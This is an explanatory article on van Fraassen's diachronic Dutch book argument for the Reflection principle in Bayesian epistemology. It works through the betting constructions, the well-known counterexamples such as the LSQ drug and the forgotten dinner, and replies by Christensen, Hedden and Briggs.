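# Van Fraassen's Diachronic Dutch Book for the Reflection Principle

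## Van Fraassen's horse-race bets and the argument for Reflection

The diachronic Dutch book for the Reflection principle is an argument in epistemology and decision theory about how far people should trust the opinions they expect to hold later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen published it in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Suppose a bettor thinks they may come to believe tomorrow that a horse has a one in three chance of winning, but thinks today that even if they do, the horse's chance would be only one in four. Van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can profit whatever happens by trading bets with this bettor at prices the bettor considers fair at the time. He concluded that a rational person defers to their own anticipated opinion, a requirement he called Reflection. The statistician Michael Goldstein had formulated essentially the same argument in 1983, as van Fraassen acknowledged in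 *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). Most philosophers find the principle implausible because it seems to have clear counterexamples, as Rescorla notes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2023). They disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with the bets.

### Credences, fair prices and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, running from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In betting terms, someone with credence 0.6 in rain considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and is equally willing to buy or sell it at that price. The fair price of a bet is the prize times the credence that the bet wins.

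A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own credences, that together lose the person money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they lose 20 cents either way. Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that credences that violate the axioms of probability always allow such a book. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that credences that obey the axioms never allow one. Without the converse, the theorem would give no reason to obey the axioms, since every set of credences might be open to exploitation.

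Few people who use these arguments are concerned with actual betting losses. The sure loss only illustrates a fault in the person's credences, on a reading that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper and that Brian Skyrms later defended. The person values the same thing differently under two descriptions, and so lacks the consistency usually called coherence.

The conditional credence in A given B is the credence in A-and-B divided by the credence in B. It is also the fair price of a conditional bet that pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A is false, and refunds the price if B is false. Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns exactly E, their new credence in A should equal their old conditional credence in A given E.

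David Lewis found a betting argument for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973 with credit to Lewis. Suppose a commuter has credence 0.5 that it will snow overnight and 0.4 that it will snow and the train will be late, so the conditional credence in a late train given snow is 0.8. The commuter nevertheless plans to have a credence of only 0.6 in a late train on waking to snow. Tonight the bookmaker charges the commuter 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it snows and the train is late, with a refund if it doesn't snow, and 10 cents for a bet that pays 20 cents if it snows. If it doesn't snow, the commuter gets the 80 cents back but loses the 10 cents. If it snows, the commuter collects 20 cents and sells the bet on the late train back for 60 cents, which by then seems a fair price. The commuter has then paid 90 cents and received 80, so the loss is again 10 cents.

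This is a diachronic Dutch book, or Dutch strategy, a plan for offering bets at different times that are each fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. If the commuter had planned to move above 0.8, the bookmaker would have bought the conditional bet tonight and sold it back in the morning. Only a plan to move to exactly 0.8 is safe. Skyrms proved the converse theorem, that people who conditionalize are immune to such strategies. Lewis's theorem covers evidence that is true, and *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) proves a counterpart for evidence that may be false.

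### What Reflection requires

Write P0 for a person's credences now, P1 for their credences at some later time, and r for a value that the later credence in A might take. Reflection is the principle that

P0(A given P1(A) = r) = r, whenever P0(P1(A) = r) is above zero.

Let n be P0(A | P1(A) = r), the present credence in A conditional on the later credence being r, and let d be P0(P1(A) = r), the present credence that the later credence will be r. Reflection requires that n = r whenever d > 0.

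Reflection implies that present credence in A equals expected future credence in A, provided the person is sure of having some precise credence in A at the later time. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's credence in A will be either 0.2 or 0.6, and thinks the two equally likely, must have credence 0.4 today. In general, P0(A) is the sum, over all the values r might take, of r times P0(P1(A) = r). This follows because, by the probability calculus, P0(A) is the average of the conditional credences n, weighted by the corresponding values of d, and Reflection sets each n equal to the corresponding r. The converse does not hold. If the same person's credence in A were 0.6 on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be 0.2, and 0.2 on the supposition that it will be 0.6, the average would still be 0.4, but both conditional credences would violate Reflection.

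A person whose present valuation lies outside the whole range of valuations they foresee is easy to exploit. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a boy called Pierino, who now regards one block as worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will regard one marble as worth three blocks. Pierino trades three marbles for a block today and buys them back for nine blocks next year, which leaves him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Bets are goods like any other, so a bettor who values a $1 ticket at 50 cents today, and is sure to value it below 20 cents tomorrow, can be exploited in the same way. But people can violate Reflection even when their present valuation is the correct average of the valuations they foresee, and exploiting them takes a more careful set of bets.

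### The bets on Table Hands

In Van Fraassen's example, a horse called Table Hands runs tomorrow. The bettor has credence 0.4 that tomorrow morning their credence in a win will be 1/3, and credence 0.3 that this will happen and the horse will lose. That leaves 0.1 for its happening and the horse winning. Their current credence in a win, conditional on having credence 1/3 in it tomorrow morning, is therefore 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 1/4, but Reflection requires 1/3.

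Today the bookmaker sells the bettor three bets. The names are only for convenience.

- The defeat bet pays $1 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 and the horse loses. Its fair price is 0.3.
- The refund bet pays $3/4 if tomorrow's credence is not 1/3. The bettor has credence 0.6 in that, so the fair price is 0.45.
- The side bet pays $1/12 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3. Its fair price is 0.4 times 1/12, or 1/30.

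The bettor has now paid 47/60 of a dollar. If tomorrow's credence is not 1/3, the bookmaker does nothing more. If it is 1/3, the defeat bet has become a plain bet against the horse. The bettor then has credence 2/3 in a defeat and so will sell the bet for 2/3 of a dollar. The bookmaker buys it back at that price before the race.

| What happens | Defeat bet brings | Refund bet brings | Side bet brings | Total received | Total paid | Net result |
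|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's credence is not 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 47/60 | −1/30 |
| It is 1/3 and Table Hands wins | 2/3 (resale) | 0 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 47/60 | −1/30 |
| It is 1/3 and Table Hands loses | 2/3 (resale) | 0 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 47/60 | −1/30 |

The odd-looking prizes are chosen so that the defeat bet and the refund bet together amount to a bet against the horse, conditional on tomorrow's credence being 1/3. The two bets cost 3/4 in total, and this price is returned if the condition fails. If the condition holds, the bettor will value the conditional bet at 2/3 and sell it at a loss of 1/12. The side bet spreads this loss over all the outcomes. The commuter's bets worked the same way, except that their condition was snow rather than a fact about the bettor's own future mind. Unlike Lewis's argument, which concerns people who have a policy for changing their credences,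 this one requires only that the bettor have a present opinion about what their credence may turn out to be.

The same steps give the loss in general. Suppose n is below r and the prize is 1. The defeat bet costs d(1 − n). The refund bet pays 1 − n if P1(A) is not r, and costs (1 − d)(1 − n). The side bet pays r − n if P1(A) = r, and costs d(r − n). The total outlay is therefore (1 − n) + d(r − n). If P1(A) is not r, the bettor gets back 1 − n from the refund bet. If P1(A) = r, the bettor gets r − n from the side bet and 1 − r from selling the defeat bet, which again makes 1 − n. So in every case

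loss = d × (r − n).

For Table Hands this is 0.4 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/30, and with stakes thirty times as large the bettor loses a dollar.

When n is above r, the bookmaker takes the other side. He buys the defeat bet and the refund bet from the bettor today. If P1(A) turns out to be r, he sells the defeat bet back tomorrow for 1 − r, which is more than the 1 − n at which the bettor valued it on that condition. The bettor still buys the side bet, which now pays n − r, because selling a bet with a negative prize is equivalent to buying one with a positive prize. The bettor loses d × (n − r).

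### What the proof takes for granted

The value of d must be above zero, since otherwise the conditional credence is undefined and the formula gives no loss. The argument also idealizes the bettor as someone who lets credences guide betting, both today and tomorrow, and who buys or sells whenever the price is fair. Hájek mentions a person who needs a dollar for the bus home and reasonably gambles at poor odds to get one, and some people do not bet at all. The value of a set of bets is also not always the sum of its members' individual values. This last problem matters less here than one might expect. Maher (1992), though a critic of the argument, presents a version in *Diachronic Rationality* in which a single bet replaces all the first day's bets, and the same can be done for Table Hands. The combined bet wins 0.30 if tomorrow's credence is 1/3 and the horse loses, loses 0.70 if the credence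 is 1/3 and the horse wins, and loses 1/30 otherwise. Its expected value is exactly zero by the bettor's present credences. The argument still assumes that the bettor judges today's bet without considering tomorrow's trade, and a bettor who knew the plan might foresee the loss.

The bookmaker works from the credences the bettor has today. He need not know which horse will win, what the bettor's credence will be tomorrow, or why it might change, and his profit is the same however things turn out.

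But the bookmaker does have to find out, the next morning, whether the bettor's credence is 1/3. Rescorla's objection centres on this requirement. Suppose the credence is 1/3, but the bookmaker thinks it isn't and so doesn't offer to buy the defeat bet. If Table Hands then loses, the bettor collects $1 from the defeat bet and $1/12 from the side bet, and finishes 30 cents ahead. Rescorla concludes that people who violate Reflection do not face a sure loss in any natural sense of the phrase. One could reply that bettors surely know their own credences, and that it is only fair for the bookmaker to know as much as the bettor. Rescorla answers that people misjudge their own credences too, and gives the example of a defence lawyer who is privately confident of a client's guilt but has talked himself into thinking otherwise. *Reflection and conditionalization*, a reply to Rescorla, defends principles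 that he rejects while granting the results some value. The objection does show that the loss is guaranteed only if the bookmaker makes no mistakes. It is less clear that this clears the bettor of incoherence if the loss was only meant to illustrate a conflict between today's valuation of a bet and tomorrow's, since that conflict exists whether or not the bookmaker notices it.

### Why van Fraassen wanted the result

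Van Fraassen had a reason to welcome the theorem, though a result that exposes everyone who doubts their future opinions to a sure loss might seem to count against the Dutch book method. Suppose a scientist gives credence 0.2 to becoming certain of some new theory within the year, and credence 0.05 to becoming certain of it although it is false. Then r is 1, d is 0.2 and n is 0.75, so the bookmaker can extract 0.2 × 0.25, which is 0.05. This matches the scientist's credence in being certain and wrong, because the loss d × (1 − n) always equals that credence when r is 1. So anyone who admits that they might become certain of a false theory seems to be incoherent.

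Rational people cannot avoid the problem by refusing to leap to theories and only conditionalizing on their evidence, because conditionalizing on a piece of evidence means becoming certain of it. Someone with a credence of 0.01 that they will accept a particular report as evidence although it is false can lose 0.01 to the same bets, which is less than the enthusiast for new theories loses.

Reflection removes the charge from both. A person who satisfies it gives credence zero to being certain of A while A is false, so the bookmaker has nothing to collect. They remain free to adopt theories that go beyond their evidence. Van Fraassen later wrote that this was largely why the principle interested him. He did not think rationality requires people to change their minds only by conditionalizing, and Reflection was a partial answer to the question "if not Conditionalization, then what?" Reflection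 is weaker than Conditionalization, since people who are sure they will conditionalize on one of a fixed range of possible pieces of evidence already have a present credence within the range of the later credences they foresee.

Reflection requires people to say, "if I become certain of this theory, it will be true," which sounds arrogant. The requirement is not quite as bad as it sounds, because anything short of certainty leaves room for error. Someone who expects to reach a credence of 0.95 must allow a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in that case. Van Fraassen suggested that the appearance of arrogance might be "a logical illusion" that comes from mistaking a first-person commitment for a claim to infallibility. Still, Reflection forbids people to admit that they might become certain of a false theory, and a reader who finds that admission sensible may feel that the bets should have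 come under suspicion instead.

### Forecasters and promises

Besides the betting argument, van Fraassen argued from calibration, the standard by which people commonly judge weather forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about a third of the days when they forecast a one-in-three chance of rain, on about half of the days when they forecast a one-in-two chance, and so on. The bettor on Table Hands thinks that on a morning when their credence is 1/3, the horse's chance is really 1/4. They are like a forecaster who announces in advance that the morning bulletin will be miscalibrated.

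By 1995 van Fraassen had stopped relying on Dutch books, which he thought tied questions about opinion to an oversimplified theory of decision. Much of his argument relied instead on the example of a weather forecaster. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent in the evening news, but his own manual for updating overnight will bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning whatever data come in. Then something is wrong with his procedures, and we can see this without considering any bets. A cruder example uses frequencies. Suppose a forecaster announces "rain" when his probability is above 2/3, and "some chance of rain" when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. Take 100 days on which he announced rain in the evening and, as his procedures made inevitable, only some chance of it in the morning. If it rained on more than 2/3 of those days, the morning bulletins understated the chance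 of rain, and if it rained on fewer than 2/3, the evening bulletins overstated it.

This is a good argument against running both bulletins from the same manual, but it does not show which of them is at fault. The evening forecast might be excellent and the overnight procedure faulty. In that case the forecaster would do well to keep the evening figure and fix the procedure, or to ignore the morning bulletin if he cannot fix it. But Reflection concerns the evening opinion alone, and it implies that this opinion is incoherent. To justify that conclusion, van Fraassen needed some reason why people cannot simply disown their later opinions.

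His reason was voluntarism, the view that stating a degree of belief expresses a commitment and does not report a mental state. On this view, saying "rain seems twice as likely as not" is closer to making a promise than to describing oneself. Someone who says "I promise to come, though I may well not" undermines the promise in making it. Van Fraassen gives the example of a man who proposes to a woman. She replies that she fully intends to marry him, and that statistics show such intentions lead to marriage in 78 per cent of cases. He may believe all of this and still feel that she has not answered him, because she has treated her intention as evidence for a forecast instead of committing herself. Van Fraassen compared such statements to "it will rain, and I do not believe that it will", which may be true but which nobody can coherently believe. In "Belief and the Will" he held that a person's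 integrity would suffer in the same way if they allowed that they might promise to marry someone and then not do it, or if they said that their credence in A, supposing that their credence in A tomorrow will be r, is something other than r.

This comparison overlooks a difference in timing. The woman with the statistics is undercutting a commitment as she makes it, whereas the bettor on Table Hands has not yet adopted tomorrow's credence and may never do so. People can and do doubt that they would keep promises they have not yet made. For example, a man on his way to visit his brother may say to his wife, "If he asks me for money I'll promise it to him, and I don't suppose I'll be able to pay." He has not yet promised anything, so he is not going back on his word, and he may be speaking honestly.

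Maher argues that even this concedes too much to the comparison. He accepts that a credence is a kind of commitment, but only a commitment to choose in a certain way now, while one has the credence. A bettor whose credence will be 1/3 tomorrow will bet accordingly then, and today expects to do so. The bettor therefore doesn't foresee breaking a commitment, but declines to endorse one in advance. Maher suggests that a better analogy is telling someone that it would be foolish of you to decide to marry them, which may be unkind but casts no doubt on your integrity.

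Van Fraassen's later statement of the defence partly answers this, because it locates the commitment in the present. If the keeper of the departmental cookie fund is asked whether they will help themselves to the money, they should answer with a refusal rather than a prediction. Similarly, people who take their own opinions seriously commit themselves now to changing their minds only in ways that they can now endorse, which is why they can rely on what they will later think. Someone who violates Reflection does then seem to lack something now. But a person can sincerely intend to manage their opinions well and still doubt that they will succeed, and van Fraassen himself allows that lapses are human and, other things being equal, permissible. He also says that integrity extends only to what is in a person's power. Given that limit, voluntarism gives people a reason not to shrug off in advance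 the careless changes of mind they could prevent, but no reason to trust a change that they could do nothing about.

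## The drug, the forgotten dinner and the case against Reflection

Most of the best-known counterexamples to Reflection involve changes of mind that people can foresee but not prevent. David Christensen and William Talbott each published one in 1991. The later opinion is a delusion in Christensen's case but perfectly reasonable in Talbott's, which defenders of Reflection have found harder to dismiss.

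### A drug that makes people believe they can fly

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs*, Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people extremely confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone has just swallowed a dose and is sure that in an hour their credence that they can fly will be 0.99. Reflection then requires their present credence to be 0.99 as well. But they have learned only that they took a drug, which is no evidence that they can fly. Christensen wrote that satisfying Reflection in such cases "would be downright stupid", a line van Fraassen later quoted.

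A sensible person in this position would ask a friend to lock them in a ground-floor room until the drug wears off. This precaution makes sense only if they expect to be confident that they can fly, and to be wrong. Someone who satisfied Reflection would see only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being both confident and wrong, and so little need for the lock.

It doesn't matter whether the person chose to take the drug, or even whether they took it. Suppose a party guest hears a rumour that the punch is drugged, and has credence 0.1 that they will soon be 0.99 confident that they can fly. If n is 0.001, the three-bet construction earns the bookmaker d × (r − n), or almost 10 cents for every dollar of the prize, even if the punch is harmless. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, makes the general point that the counterexamples require only that people give some credence to a mishap, not that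 one occurs. It is hard to see how admitting one's own fallibility could be a mistake.

Christensen also describes a conflict between Reflection and the laws of probability that involves no drug. Let A be the proposition that tomorrow I will have no credence above 0.90. If my credence in A tomorrow is 0.95, then I do have a credence above 0.90, and A is false. So my credence in A now, conditional on my credence in A being 0.95 tomorrow, must be 0 according to the laws of probability and 0.95 according to Reflection. Nobody who gives any credence to ending up in this state can satisfy both. Van Fraassen replies that the example falls outside his scope, because he is concerned only with people whose opinions about their own current opinions are entirely correct. That is a reasonable idealization, but it means that Reflection applies only to people who obey the laws of probability and are also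 sure that tomorrow they will know what their own opinions are.

### A forgotten dinner

In Talbott's *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology*, someone is eating spaghetti for dinner and is certain of it. They know that in a year they will have forgotten what they ate tonight, but will remember that they have spaghetti at about one dinner in ten. They therefore foresee that their credence in a year that they ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires them to have that credence now, while they are eating the spaghetti.

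The diner is rational at both times. Tonight they believe what they can see and taste. In a year they will have forgotten the dinner, which is not an error of reasoning, and will go by the only relevant information they have left.

Talbott contrasts the diner with a drinker, who expects that by the end of the evening they will be overconfident about driving home. In Maher's version, a person is sure that they cannot drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks they will be sure that they can, so n is 0 and r is 1. Because the drinker's later belief is irrational, a defender of Reflection could deal with this case, and with LSQ, by limiting the principle to people who expect to stay rational. That limit would not deal with the diner, who expects to stay rational and still violates Reflection.

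A counterexample to Reflection need not involve forgetting. Frank Arntzenius (2003) describes a traveller to Shangri-La whose route, by the mountains or by the sea, depends on the toss of a fair coin. Travellers who go by the mountains keep their memories of the journey, while those who go by the sea have theirs replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains. A traveller crossing the mountains is certain of the route, and nobody will tamper with their memory. Yet they know that on arrival their credence that they came by the mountains should fall to 0.5, because they would have the same memories if they had come by the sea.

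Tonight the bookmaker sells the diner, for 95 cents, a bet that pays $1 if they are eating spaghetti. In a year he buys it back for 10 cents, by then a fair price, and the diner has lost 85 cents. Talbott denies that this shows any irrationality. If the diner thought a bookmaker was likely to approach them, they could videotape the dinner. The later offer would also be a clue, because people don't usually ask to buy a year-old bet on a particular meal unless something about the meal makes the bet worth buying. These replies show that the scheme would be hard to carry out. But a videotape or a clue would change the case by raising the diner's later credence above 0.1. The replies don't address a diner who has no tape and suspects nothing.

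Talbott's other reply is that the loss may be harmless because it belongs to a series of bets that is profitable overall. Suppose the diner sells $1 bets on spaghetti for a hundred forgotten dinners, at 12 cents each. They take in $12 and pay out about $10. Tonight's dinner is one of the ten or so on which they lose, but they could not have identified those dinners without remembering the menus. A bookmaker could make the series unprofitable by asking only about dinners on which he had already sold the diner a bet. The diner would then be unlucky rather than inconsistent, because he would be profiting from information they once had and have lost.

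### The married couple

If the diner and the person on LSQ are both rational, something other than irrationality must explain their sure losses. Christensen finds an explanation by imagining the same bets offered to a married couple with a joint bank account. Suppose a husband has credence 0.5 that his wife's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8. Conditional on hers being 0.8, his own credence in rain is only 0.6. The bookmaker then makes three bets with them.

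- The husband pays $8 for a bet that pays $20 if his wife's credence is 0.8 and it stays dry. He gets the $8 back if her credence is not 0.8.
- The husband pays $2 for a bet that pays $4 if her credence is 0.8.
- If her credence is 0.8, the wife accepts $4 in return for a promise to pay $20 if it stays dry.

Each bet is fair to the spouse who makes it. If the wife's credence is not 0.8, the husband gets his $8 back and the account is down $2. If it is 0.8, the couple have paid $10 and received $8, with $4 from the husband's second bet and $4 from the wife's. If the weather is dry, the $20 he wins covers the $20 she owes, and if it is wet, neither sum is owed. So the account loses $2 whatever happens. These are the bets on Table Hands with the wife in place of the later self, except that the husband's conditional bet combines the defeat bet and the refund bet.

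If a sure loss of this kind proved that people must defer to their later selves, it would equally prove that they must defer to their spouses. Christensen calls the corresponding principle Solidarity, which requires one spouse's credence in A, supposing that the other's credence in A is r, to be r. Nobody accepts Solidarity as a requirement of rationality. The husband may know something about the weather that his wife doesn't, or may think her a poor judge of it. The bookmaker profits because two people value the same bet differently, which doesn't make either of them incoherent. Christensen thinks the same is true of one person at two times, so someone who believed something yesterday and disbelieves it today hasn't contradicted themselves.

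This diagnosis also threatens the betting argument for conditionalization, which relies on bets at two times too. Rescorla denies that violating Reflection by itself leads to a sure loss, but finds that following an updating rule other than conditionalization does lead to one, even if nobody is infallible about credences. This difference doesn't answer Christensen, who doubts that a loss from bets made at two times reveals incoherence.

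### Whether a later self is like another person

Briggs thinks that Christensen goes too far. People use their credences for inference and planning, which require more agreement between their earlier and later selves than two strangers would have. People should be free to change their minds, but they should not adopt policies for doing so that make no sense to them now. Briggs thinks conditionalization is strict enough to rule out such policies while still letting people change their opinions. This is a good reason not to plan on being capricious, but it gives little reason to accept Reflection in full, and Briggs doesn't claim otherwise. The guest who worries about the punch hasn't adopted any policy of coming to believe they can fly.

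Hedden takes the opposite view in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that the relation between one person's opinions at two times matters no more to rationality than the relation between two people's opinions. He considers an apparent counterexample, a physicist called Fickle Frank who holds four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who hold a dozen interpretations between them do not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. If a body of evidence supports only one set of credences, Frank must have the wrong credences for most of the day, and we can criticize him without any rule about how opinions should change. The same approach gives the right answer about the dinner, since the diner's evidence supports near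 certainty tonight and a credence of 0.1 in a year.

Much depends on the claim that evidence supports only one set of credences, which many epistemologists reject. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace rules about change with rules about a single time fail. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that a person should sometimes keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported but their later evidence does not, partly because dropping them would expose the person to simple Dutch books. These arguments therefore still have defenders.

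Hedden supports his view with a puzzle about personal identity. A woman steps into a machine in New York that destroys her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one duplicate, both or neither. Suppose she learns beforehand what each duplicate will believe about quantum mechanics. She can decide how far to trust those beliefs without knowing whether either duplicate will be her, but she needs to know what evidence the duplicates will have.

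He therefore thinks that the bets beg the question. He compares them to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Today's self prefers to accept today's bets whatever tomorrow's self will do, and tomorrow's self prefers to accept the later bet whatever happened today. Together they lose money, though neither is irrational. Hedden says that the two selves share an interest but disagree about how to promote it, like the couple with the joint account. This is his answer to the objection that people care about their future selves, while the prisoners are indifferent to each other.

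People still have reason to take their later opinions into account. Suppose a patient knows that reading the blood test results in a sealed envelope will make them optimistic, whatever the results are. Hedden thinks the patient should already be optimistic, because the later self will have read the results. A spouse who had read them would deserve the same trust. People defer to weather forecasters on similar grounds. If Hedden is right, Reflection and Solidarity hold in the same circumstances, namely when the later self or other person is better informed and reasons well.

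### Van Fraassen's defence without bets

When he answered his critics in 1995, van Fraassen restated Reflection in a more general form, on which a person's present opinion about A must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have about it. This version also covers vague opinions, such as the opinion that rain is between two and three times as likely as not.

For people with precise credences, the general principle is as demanding as the original. Van Fraassen shows this with a quantity that equals 1 − r if P1(A) = r and A is true, −r if P1(A) = r and A is false, and 0 if P1(A) is not r. Provided the person knows their own credence tomorrow, their expected value for this quantity will then be zero whatever that credence is. The general principle therefore requires an expected value of zero today. Today's value is

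d × [n(1 − r) − (1 − n)r] = d × (n − r),

so n must equal r whenever d is above zero. Apart from its sign, this is the bookmaker's profit, although nobody has made a bet.

The general principle therefore doesn't help the person on LSQ, who foresees only one later credence, 0.99. Van Fraassen deals with such cases by asking whether the change of mind is within the person's control. Suppose a team of scientists discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people materialists in philosophy. One of the scientists, who is not a materialist, learns that she will have the deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that, like the keeper of the cookie fund, she should respond with a commitment and not a prediction. She can discount her growing sympathy for materialism, just as people who forecast rain from the pain of their chilblains learn to discount the pain when the condition gets worse.

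Van Fraassen holds that if the change is beyond her control, the result will not be a genuine opinion of hers, any more than what people say in their sleep or under hypnosis. Reflection applies only to genuine opinions, so it does not cover times when a person will be dead or too disabled to have any. He presents this as a defence of the principle, not a revision. Richard Jeffrey had proposed revising it to cover only changes of mind that the person considers reasonable.

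The two proposals may not differ much. A person on LSQ might jump off a roof because they think they can fly, and the locked room is there to stop them. It is hard to explain why they would jump if they have no opinion about whether they can fly. If their state fails to count as an opinion only because they now think they will reach it irrationally, the defence amounts to Jeffrey's restriction. Van Fraassen admits that there is a slippery slope from clear disability to ordinary drunkenness. He objects that Maher's drinker is unrealistic, since people can't be sure that ten drinks will make them overconfident rather than gloomy. But anyone with precise credences violates Reflection if they give some credence to becoming overconfident and would not trust that confidence.

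The diner is a harder case for van Fraassen, because the later credence of 0.1 is a considered opinion, not a sign of disability. He discusses a version in which a person forgets having eaten a croissant for breakfast. He suggests that a year later the person should have a definite opinion about how many croissants they were eating per week, but a totally vague one about any particular day. A totally vague opinion excludes nothing, so it doesn't conflict with being sure of the croissant today. But someone who knows only that it rained on a tenth of the days last March would normally give credence 0.1 to rain on any one of them, and calibration, the standard van Fraassen himself applied to forecasters, favours doing so. He also concedes that vagueness doesn't help a person who is completely certain now and gives some credence to having a definitely lower opinion later. Spohn (2023) instead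 adds a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes, and so treats the original principle as incomplete.

By dropping the bets, van Fraassen also gives up the sense of "incoherent" in which violating Reflection exposes people to a sure loss. He still calls violations incoherent, but he now means that they are self-undermining. He ends by suggesting that he and his critics may disagree only about what to call rational.

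### Rational Joe

In *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock defend the principle as a description of a mildly idealized agent called Rational Joe. As Briggs describes him, Joe avoids obvious blunders, such as offering two-to-one odds on both outcomes of a coin toss. He sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a hypothesis, but corrects the error when he notices it. He expects his overestimates and underestimates to balance, so he can treat his expected later credence as correct.

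To satisfy Reflection, Joe must expect his errors to balance at every credence he might reach, not just on average. People who expect to overreact to news in both directions may foresee no error on average, but they violate Reflection because n differs from r for each credence they might reach. Joe must also expect to keep his evidence. The diner foresees no error in weighing evidence but violates Reflection by expecting to forget the dinner.

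*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from present credences to a set of possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. People who satisfy Reflection therefore foresee changes that could be modelled as learning, unlike someone who expects to take LSQ or to forget a dinner.

Green and Hitchcock concede that the principle can be overridden when people have reason to think they are not like Joe. Briggs compares following Joe's example anyway to copying angels, who never apologize because they have done nothing wrong. Briggs also objects that Green and Hitchcock's defence leaves unclear what the Dutch book proves. The bookmaker can take money from the guest who fears the punch as easily as from the bettor on Table Hands. If the guest's loss reveals no fault, defenders of Dutch book arguments need to explain why a similar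 loss counts against someone who fails to conditionalize.

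## The persuasive magician and Briggs's account of self-trust

Briggs tries to explain why the party guest's loss is innocent while the loss of someone who fails to conditionalize is not. The explanation begins with how far people should trust their later opinions. The most instructive case is a later opinion that deserves much, but not complete, trust.

### A magician who is usually right

Briggs adapts an example from Maher in which a magician called Persi is about to report how a fair coin landed. A spectator is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows the result, and thinks Persi will guess if he doesn't. But Persi is so eloquent that the spectator will become certain of whatever he reports.

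Let A be the proposition that the coin landed heads. The spectator has credence 0.5 that they will become certain of heads. Given that they do, there is a 0.9 chance that Persi knew and a 0.05 chance that he guessed correctly, so n is 0.95, but Reflection requires it to be 1. The bookmaker can therefore collect 0.5 × 0.05 of the prize, or 2.5 cents per dollar.

Persi's word is good evidence, unlike confidence that comes from LSQ. Ignoring his word would be as foolish as trusting it completely. If Reflection stopped applying whenever people expected to misjudge something, the spectator would have no guidance about how much to believe.

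### When Reflection holds exactly

Briggs first states a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection. Consider all the bodies of evidence B that a person might acquire between now and later, described so that exactly one of them is true. The principle says that n = r provided the person is now certain of two things:

- They will conditionalize. For every B, P0(P1(A given B) = P0(A given B)) = 1.
- Their evidence will be true. For every B, P0(B given P1(B) = 1) = 1.

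Briggs also assumes that people know their own present credences and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

The proof uses only the probability calculus. Suppose a doctor knows that either of two laboratory reports would justify a credence of 0.8 in an infection, and that no other report would. If the doctor is sure to receive a true report and respond to it correctly, she will end up with a credence of 0.8 only if one of those two reports comes back. Her present credence in the infection is 0.8 given either report, so it is also 0.8 given that one or the other comes back, however likely each is. In general, supposing that P1(A) = r amounts to supposing that the true B is one of those that support A to degree r. The present credence in A given each of those Bs is r, so the credence given that one of them is true is an average of rs, which is also r.

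Each of the familiar counterexamples violates at least one of the conditions. The diner expects not to conditionalize, because they will forget. LSQ might corrupt people's reasoning or give them false evidence, and either would violate a condition. Persi's spectator expects to become certain on evidence that supports a credence of only 0.95.

The conditions are sufficient for Reflection but not necessary. Rational Joe, whose expected errors cancel out, satisfies Reflection without being certain that he will conditionalize. Briggs regards this as something of a lucky coincidence, since Joe defers because he doesn't know which way he will err rather than because he is confident in his judgement.

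### Correcting for expected error

Few people can be certain that they will always conditionalize on true evidence, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else. Let D be the error that a person expects in a later credence of r. For each B, take the difference between r and the present credence in A given both B and P1(A) = r. Then average these differences, weighting each by how likely B is if P1(A) = r:

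D = the sum over B of [r − P0(A given B and P1(A) = r)] × P0(B given P1(A) = r).

D is positive if the person expects to be overconfident and negative if they expect to be underconfident. Distorted Reflection is then

P0(A given P1(A) = r) = r − D.

Briggs considers two versions of Persi's case. In the first, nothing in Persi's manner shows whether he is guessing. Only a report of heads can make the spectator certain of heads, and it supports a credence of 0.95, so D is 0.05. In the second, Persi speaks faster when he guesses, but the spectator will be too charmed to take this into account. Given that they end up certain of heads, there is a 0.9 chance that the report was slow, which would justify certainty, and a 0.1 chance that it was quick, which would justify only 0.5. D is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is also 0.05. So n is 0.95 in both versions, although the spectator expects a certain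 small error in the first and a small chance of a large error in the second.

Distorted Reflection is an identity. Averaging P0(A given B and P1(A) = r) over the Bs gives n, so D equals r − n, and the formula reduces to n = r − (r − n). Everyone who obeys the probability calculus satisfies it, so it cannot rule out even the opinion of a spectator who wrongly thinks Persi infallible and therefore sets D at zero.

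Briggs acknowledges this and compares the formula to Bayes's theorem, which also follows from the calculus and is useful because its parts are easier to judge than the whole. A spectator may have no idea how likely heads is given that they end up convinced, but a fair idea of how often Persi guesses. The formula also helps explain the Dutch book in another way. The bookmaker's profit, d × (r − n), equals d × D, which is the person's credence that they will reach the opinion times the error they expect in it.

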